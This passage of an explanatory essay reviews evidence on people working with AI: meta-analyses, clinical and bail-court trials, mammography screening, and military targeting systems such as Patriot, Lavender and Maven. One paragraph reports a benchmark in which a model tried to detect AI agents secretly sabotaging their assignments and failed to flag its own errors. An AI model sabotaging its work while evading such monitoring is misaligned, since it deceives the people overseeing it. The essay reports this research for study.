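Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that had tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which supplied 370 results. To combine tests with different scoring systems, they converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores,

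with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. If it is ten points on some test, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

People with an AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an average g of −0.23. On the ten-point test, that is a gain of 6.4 points by the easier standard and a loss of 2.3 points by the stricter one. The stricter comparison also came out differently for different kinds of experiment:

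| Results included | Average g against the better of person and AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI at the start | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person at the start | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the gap between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference than the type of task. In one set of tests, people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying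 birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the mammogram experiment, in which experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. If the pattern holds, then as AI outperforms people on more tasks, adding a person will more often produce worse results than using the AI alone.

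This result may not hold for every current system. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that most of the experiments used AI from before today's leading LLMs, often simple software that sorts cases into categories. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. The standard is also slightly too strict, because choosing the better of person and AI after seeing their scores overstates the winner's performance, as with the best tool in DASH-3.

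### The most that people could add

As in Meehl's broken-leg cases, a person working with an AI beats the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derived formal conditions from this kind of error count and applied them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a pair can do better despite some automation bias if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes.

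Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how many errors people could correct on tasks ranging from science questions to spotting deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted. Several people also answered each item without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer counted. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of items and people on 49.9 per cent. On 8.9 per cent, the AI was wrong and people were right. The rest follows by subtraction:

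| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

The AI alone answered 68.9 per cent of the 952 test items correctly, and human answers were correct on another 8.9 per cent, so someone who always knew which answer to take would score 77.8 per cent. The best combination that Xu and colleagues tested scored 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from luck.

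Switching from the AI's answer to the people's would introduce an error on about three items for every one it would correct, so careless selection can reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues mainly used the AI's confidence to decide when to switch. Under their basic rule, they used the AI's answer when its confidence was above a cut-off and the people's answer when it was below.

The items on which the AI was least confident were also hard for people. On these 122 test items, the AI was right 37.7 per cent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 35.2 per cent of the time, so leaving all of these items to people would have lowered the score. Choosing the correct answer whenever the AI or the majority had it would have scored 53.3 per cent, but the AI's confidence did not show which answer to choose.

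On the deception tasks, the model's confidence figures did not even help to find its mistakes. A common measure of such figures is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.81 on the general benchmark but about 0.50, no better than chance, on the deception tasks. On one deception task, which was to recognise when an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its assignment, the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the time and still highly confident. Lowering all its confidence figures would make them more realistic on average but would not show which answers were wrong.

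Even 77.8 per cent may be impossible for any method to reach, because some of the people's right answers were probably lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right on about half the items that the AI gets wrong, but nobody can tell in advance which half. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can calculate complementarity only after they know the right answers, which is too late to help a nurse decide about the next patient.

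Experts, however, might add more than the laypeople Xu and colleagues recruited, since the tasks were chosen partly because AI was known to beat laypeople at them. The study also found differences between people and the AI that a better method of combining their judgements might use. In one deception test, people noticed when an assistant was trying to get personal information, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

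### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the probability is 83.1 per cent.

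Now suppose the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. Its agreement adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence will believe the probability is 83 per cent and may start a dangerous treatment. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and their model shows when it makes advice harmful.

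In the model, a person and an AI estimate some unknown quantity, such as how much a patient's blood pressure will fall. Each of them has some of the many small pieces of evidence about it. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has:

overlap = pieces of evidence that both have / pieces that the AI has.

Precision measures how accurate an estimate is, and it rises in proportion to the number of pieces of evidence. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h the precision of the person's evidence, a that of the AI's, and v the overlap. The average squared errors are then:

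person alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

person with the AI, counting shared evidence twice: 1 / (p + h + a) + 2va / (p + h + a)²

The second part of the last formula is the penalty for overlap, which disappears if the person and the AI have no evidence in common. Suppose p and h are both 1 and the person already has 60 per cent of the AI's evidence. The table gives the average squared errors for three AI systems, so lower is better.

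| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Person with AI, combining perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (much weaker than the person's) | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 (equal) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 (stronger) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly less accurate, because double-counting loses more accuracy than the AI adds. With the equal AI, the two together do better than either alone. With the strong AI, the person does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, so on accuracy alone the AI should decide. For a person who double-counts, advice starts to help when the AI's precision passes 0.4, and replacing her becomes better above about 1.2.

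These thresholds move with the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps her. If she has more than 75 per cent of it in this example, the pair never beats the better of its members, and whichever is more accurate should decide alone. (The figure of 75 per cent depends on p and h, but the 50 per cent does not.)

A person who combined the evidence perfectly would beat the AI at every level in the table. In this model, then, the only reason to replace the person is that she makes mistakes in using advice, and she could learn to make fewer. Also in this model, a high score on a standard test is a poor guide to an AI's usefulness as an adviser. A system that gets better at reading scans may add little for a radiologist who already reads them well, while a weaker system that has searched ten years of records might add a lot.

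These results come from a theoretical model, which assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are and that double-counting is their only mistake. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work, so a hospital cannot yet tell which row of the table applies to it.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested an algorithm's advice to judges at first hearings, where the judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to estimate the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns these risks into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim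 data from their trial. The data cover 948 cases in which judges received the recommendation and 943 in which they did not.

Seeing the algorithm's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 70 per cent of cases to about 76 per cent. But judges required cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the recommendation, while the algorithm would have required cash bail in about 36 per cent.

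The researchers faced the same missing data as in the New York bail study, but random assignment let them compare errors in the two groups. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and in each group the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released. Without the advice, judges release 75 people, of whom 60 behave well. That is 15 wrong releases and N − 60 needless demands for bail, for a total of N − 45 errors. With the advice, judges release 74 people, of whom 60 behave well. That is 14 wrong releases and N − 60 needless demands for bail, for a total of N − 46 errors, so the advice prevents one error whatever the value of N.

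In the real data, the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Since the algorithm never set bail by itself, the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it made significantly more errors than the judges, with or without its advice, when the researchers counted missed court dates or new violent crimes. In particular, it would have set cash bail for more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results.

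This result seems to conflict with the New York study, in which the algorithm did better than many judges. But that algorithm was trained on a very large number of local cases, while the Dane County tool is a simple score combined with a rule about how much risk the county accepts. The error rate here also counts a needless demand for bail and a wrong release as equally bad. A county that worried much more about wrong releases might prefer the stricter algorithm.

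The small effect on judges is typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on such tools and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Advice that judges mostly ignore can do little harm, but it also cannot make a judge and a tool do better together than either would alone.

### Doctors with language models

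In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some using GPT-4 and others using only their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and so also did better than the physicians who used it.

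Newer trials have been more favourable to AI assistance. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, describe a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' handling of cases that unfolded step by step. They add that recent gains may depend on training doctors or changing how they work with the model, not just on giving them access to it.

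In one trial, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, their list included the right one 62.3 per cent of the time without the assistant and 74.6 per cent with it, a gain of 12.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was right 47.8 per cent of the time without the assistant and 57.0 per cent with it, but that gain could be due to chance.

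The comparison favoured the assistant because the doctors without it, unlike those in Goh's study, could not look anything up. The cases were also unusually difficult, and the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, appears among the researchers' affiliations. Seeing the assistant's main suggestion may also have misled doctors when it was wrong. Their first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden, although this difference was not statistically significant.

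The trial's main result is evidence of augmentation, since it compares doctors with and without the assistant. The average consultation also took 10.7 per cent longer with the assistant. Ferrario and colleagues criticise the usual definition of complementarity for ignoring drawbacks like this, as well as the size of the gain. A pair that is right 31 per cent of the time achieves complementarity if each member alone is right 30 per cent of the time, however long they take and however poor 31 per cent is. For a family doctor with a full waiting room, a 12-point gain in accuracy may justify an extra minute on a ten-minute consultation, but a one-point gain would not.

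### What a written case leaves out

Even if GPT-4 alone does better than doctors who have GPT-4, it may not follow that AI should replace the doctors. Some later results favour AI even more. Margondai and colleagues describe a vendor's test on 304 difficult published cases, in which an AI system was right 80 to 85.5 per cent of the time and 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists who were not allowed to use a search engine or consult a colleague, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would do at work.

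Written cases also leave out the work of examining the patient, deciding which facts matter and putting them into words. The AI's score depends on somebody having done that work, and allowing doctors to use a search engine would not fix this. Real patients may not mention the important symptom, or may mention it only as they are leaving. A doctor may also notice that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone has written anything down.

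In a trial that uses written cases, the doctor has no information about the patient that the AI lacks. Her training may still help her interpret the facts, but she has lost her main advantage, which is separate evidence. Such a trial therefore comes close to the conditions of high overlap in which the Bayesian model predicts that the pair will do worse than its better member. The same doctor and AI might do much better together on a ward, where she can gather evidence of her own.

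Simulated consultations are more realistic. In the Spanish trial, the assistant could use only what it heard in the conversation, so it depended on the doctor to ask the right questions. The opinion article *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites research in which LLMs did better at some final diagnoses than at listing the possibilities from incomplete information. Scores on complete written cases may therefore not carry over to the start of a consultation, when much of the information is still missing.

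A doctor at the bedside has information that a written case leaves out, but it helps only if she uses it well. The New York judges saw the defendants in person, and many still did worse than an algorithm that had only the files. An AI may also gain access to the missing information, since software can now question patients and a camera might detect that someone is grey and sweating. The written-case trials are therefore weak evidence for removing the doctor, but that doesn't mean she must stay.

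A better test would use real patients, but the AI would not have to treat any of them. As in Dane County, researchers could show the AI's recommendation to doctors for a random half of patients, hide it for the rest, and record what the AI would have done in every case. They could then measure whether the advice helped the doctors and calculate a range for how well the AI would have done alone. The range would be wide if doctors and the AI often chose different treatments, because researchers could not observe how patients would have fared under the treatment the doctor rejected.

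## Which ways of dividing the work have succeeded?

In experiments, people working with an AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, but in most of those experiments both worked on every case. A hospital can instead give the software and the staff different jobs. There are four main ways to do this, shown here for the sepsis ward.

| Arrangement | What happens on the ward | Effect on the nurse's time |
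|---|---|---|
| The machine sorts | Software decides which patients get a second examination | Saves time on low-risk patients |
| The machine checks | The nurse decides, and the software interrupts if it disagrees | Adds time, mainly when they disagree |
| The machine narrows | Software lists a few likely causes and the nurse picks one | Could go either way |
| The machine decides alone | Software handles one kind of case without her | Saves nearly all the time on those cases |

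### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calls this work repetitive, because radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers.

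Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system. The system highlighted suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results.

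| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI did 44.2 per cent fewer readings, which saves about 800 hours if each reading takes a minute. They also found 76 more cancers, with almost no change in the false-alarm rate.

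Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and cancers at that stage do not always progress. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, is a better measure of what screening misses. That rate was 12 per cent lower with the AI, but the difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if the results ruled out an increase of 20 per cent, which they did.

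The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it, so the AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers but 76 more cancers detected at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may account for a few. Only longer follow-up can separate these explanations or show whether the AI saves lives.

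The trial also cannot separate the effects of sorting and highlighting. Sorting must account for most of the saved readings, while highlighting may account for many of the extra cancers. A low score could make a radiologist look less carefully, as missing prompts seemed to do in the British eye-tracking study. If that happened in Sweden, the interval cancers suggest that other benefits offset it. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that software can safely direct radiologists' attention in this kind of screening, where nearly every image is normal and a person still reads each one.

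### Learning to defer

A simple sorting system gives people the cases on which the software is least confident, which fails if people find those cases hard too. Learning to defer means training a model to hand over the cases on which a person is likelier to be right. It hands over a case when

chance that the person is right − chance that the software is right > cost of the person's time.

Suppose a ward has 100 patients of each of two kinds. The software correctly assesses 60 of the first kind and 85 of the second, while the nurse correctly assesses 50 and 95. The software alone gets 145 right. Giving the nurse the first kind, where the software is less confident, lowers the total to 135, while giving the nurse the second kind instead raises it to 155, even though the software is fairly good at those cases.

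In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a related system, CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to rely on clinicians. On stored British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25 per cent without missing more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. Because the images were old, the test could not show how radiologists would behave once they received only the cases the system chose for them.

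A model that decides which cases to hand to people needs records of how people judged the same kinds of case, and those records go out of date. If it was trained on decisions by nurses who had ten minutes per patient, it will overestimate the accuracy of a nurse who has two. Handing her more cases makes her less accurate on all of them, so under information overload the threshold for handing her another case has to rise as her queue grows.

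### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

The software can also give its answer after the person has made her own judgement, so it cannot influence her initial view. If it interrupts her only when it disagrees, it adds almost no work otherwise.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a checker of this kind, called AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The newer version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and shows one of three signals:

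- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and she can choose whether to open the advice.
- Red means a safety problem, and she must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, although she can still overrule it.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

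*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool at 15 clinics. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. This meant one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

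The software alone made little difference in the first month. Treatment errors fell by 4.3 per cent, which could be chance, and clinicians left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among clinicians who could not see the warnings.

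Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the notes and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. Even when the tool's last signal about treatment was green, the raters found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits, compared with 68 per cent when it was red.

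The study did not show that patients in the AI group did better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of them and 4.3 per cent of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, selected the raters, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employs several of the study's authors, so the results needed a more independent test.

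*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool. It counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as patients who came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

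The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Independent doctors again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with the tool. Both studies are therefore evidence that the checker improves recorded decisions, but neither shows that it improves patients' health. Failures were rare in both groups, so better decisions might prevent only a few.

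The two studies found different effects on visit length. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, a clinician working an eight-hour shift would see about 29 patients instead of 37. In the second, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. One possible reason is that managers in the first study pressed clinicians to resolve the warnings, while the second study added no incentives to use the tool.

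Breast screening can use the same order. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. The AI could then send an image to their joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' judgement from the AI's influence but, unlike the approach in MASAI, saves no reading time.

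### Choosing from a short list

Software can also discard unlikely answers and leave the person to choose among the rest. It can do this with a prediction set, a short list that contains the right answer in a stated share of cases, such as 90 per cent. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known. It records the probability that the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis and ranks these from highest to lowest. The 90th is 0.15, so for each new patient the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.93, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 0.45, heart failure 0.30 and a blood clot in the lung 0.18, the list contains all three, and the doctor can see from its length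 that the prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble past ones, and it applies only on average across all patients. If one patient in nine has a rare disease, the lists could include the right answer for half of those patients and 95 per cent of the others, and still include it for 90 per cent of patients overall.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a randomised experiment. Members of the public identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw prediction sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers, although the experimenters had matched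 how often the two kinds of list contained the right answer. The lists did not consistently make people faster than having no help.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large image-labelling study in which people got better results when they had to choose from the algorithm's list of possible answers than when they could also pick an answer outside it. People who could leave the list presumably did so too often when the right answer was on it, which resembles the broken-leg problem.

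*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game of fighting a spreading wildfire by choosing which burning square to deal with next. An AI scored the squares, and players could choose only those with scores close enough to the best one. The researchers tried different cut-offs to find how much freedom worked best. With this help, players scored about 30 per cent higher than people playing alone and just over 2 per cent higher than the AI alone.

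This is complementarity, and it did not depend on players judging when to trust the AI. But a gain of 2 per cent over the AI may not justify a person's time, especially in an emergency when the AI can act at once. The strict version is also much riskier in a hospital than in a game, because it would sometimes prevent a doctor from choosing a diagnosis she knew was right.

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it remains unclear how much the lists help people make decisions, because the guarantee isn't clearly connected to the decision-maker's goals. For example, a list of "indigestion or heart attack" may be right 90 per cent of the time, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how likely a heart attack is and how bad it would be to miss one. Short lists seem most useful when the options are about equally serious and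 the person has information the software lacks.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a screening decision about this disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild damage, it refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months.

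In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested 900 people at ten American primary-care sites. The software detected 87 per cent of patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 patients had such damage, the software would catch 87, miss 13 and wrongly refer 81 others. Nearly half of its referrals would therefore be unnecessary.

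This system could work alone because the task has several unusual features. It involves answering one yes-or-no question from standard photographs, which contain most of the evidence a human grader would use, and researchers can check the answers against expert readings. The software gives no result if the photographs are too poor, and its authorisation excluded people already diagnosed with the disease. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct. A wrongly referred patient attends an unnecessary appointment, and because the damage usually develops slowly, the next year's screening may catch a missed case.

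Sepsis has almost none of these features. The evidence is scattered across monitors, laboratory results and conversations, doctors disagree about who has it, and a missed case can be fatal within hours. Good accuracy in eye screening is therefore little reason to start treatment automatically from a sepsis score. Eye-screening software saves all the time doctors would have spent reading the photographs, but clinic staff still have to take them, and specialists have to see everyone the software refers, including patients referred wrongly.

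### Explanations, confidence and committing first

When a person and software judge the same case, designers have tried to make the person more selective about following the software's advice by explaining it, showing how confident the software is, or having the person answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared these methods in an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some received advice with an explanation or confidence figure. Others had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did but did not eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that helped them most.

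Explaining an AI's advice to the people using it has a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations improved the results of people working with an AI. In Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiments, a chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people usually accepted them anyway. An explanation takes time to read, and it helps only if readers can spot a flaw in it faster than they could solve the problem themselves.

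A confidence figure takes only seconds to read, so it is more attractive under information overload. Cues about ChatGPT's likely accuracy helped doctors in the trial described earlier. But if the figure does not separate right answers from wrong ones, as GPT-5-mini's did not on the deception tasks, a doctor who relies on it will check the wrong cases.

Newer results on committing first are mixed. In a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, doctors who first diagnosed each case alone were still sometimes misled by the model's mistakes. In a 2025 trial with 70 doctors, Selin Everett and colleagues found that doctors were 75 per cent accurate with the usual reference sources, 85 per cent when they saw an AI's opinion first, and 82 per cent when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, so the trial is not evidence that committing first makes doctors more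 accurate on average, though it might still protect them when the AI is wrong.

Committing to a judgement before seeing the software's advice also takes the most time. A nurse who spends five minutes reaching her own view and one more comparing it with the software's may make fewer mistakes, but she gets through her queue more slowly than she would without the software. A ward with too little time could reserve this step for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a patient home, and let nurses see the advice immediately for the rest.

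## What happened when armed forces used these systems at speed?

Firing a missile is even harder to reverse than sending a patient home, and the people deciding may have only a minute or two. Armed forces used computers to support such decisions long before LLMs existed. In two of the best-known disasters, one crew misread accurate information from its computer and another trusted its computer's mistaken output.

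### The Vincennes, the Patriots and Petrov

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending the radio signal of a military F-14. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

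The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The ship's large screens also did not show altitude, so someone had to read changing figures from a small screen and work out the trend during a gunfight.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. In both cases, the software had misidentified the aircraft. It classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, which seemed to confirm the classification. A British board of inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general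 and had spent too little time on spotting false alarms.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, which gave Patriot batteries many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Sepsis alerts have the same base-rate problem, but a false alarm from Patriot could kill a pilot.

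The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who stopped a machine's mistake. In September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warning. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons.

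Petrov had grounds for doubt that did not come from the satellite system. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. The Patriot operators had no comparable reason to doubt the classification, and their only other check supported it. Human review therefore helps most when the reviewer has separate evidence and enough time to use it. Petrov's decision is a single case, so it does not show how often other officers in his position would have made the same choice.

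### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. They said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked up to 37,000 of them. The army had checked a sample and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

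At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking each person's sex would catch the women on the list but none of the men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently before a strike. The army's account and the officers' account conflict most over how carefully people checked the targets. Outsiders cannot settle this because the officers are anonymous and the army's records are secret.

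Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes Lavender as a decision-support system because humans ultimately make the decisions. That description is fair even if every claim +972 Magazine makes about Lavender is true, because an officer who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds is still in the loop. But the label doesn't indicate whether he could have noticed a mistake.

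### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the main American system of this kind. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, and uses AI to find possible targets. Anthropic's Claude, an LLM inside Maven, helps planners sort the information and set priorities. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) explains that this status is meant to secure Maven's funding.

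According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, which could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added LLMs and about 5,000 afterwards. The target counts don't show how many targets were correct. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why Maven had chosen them.

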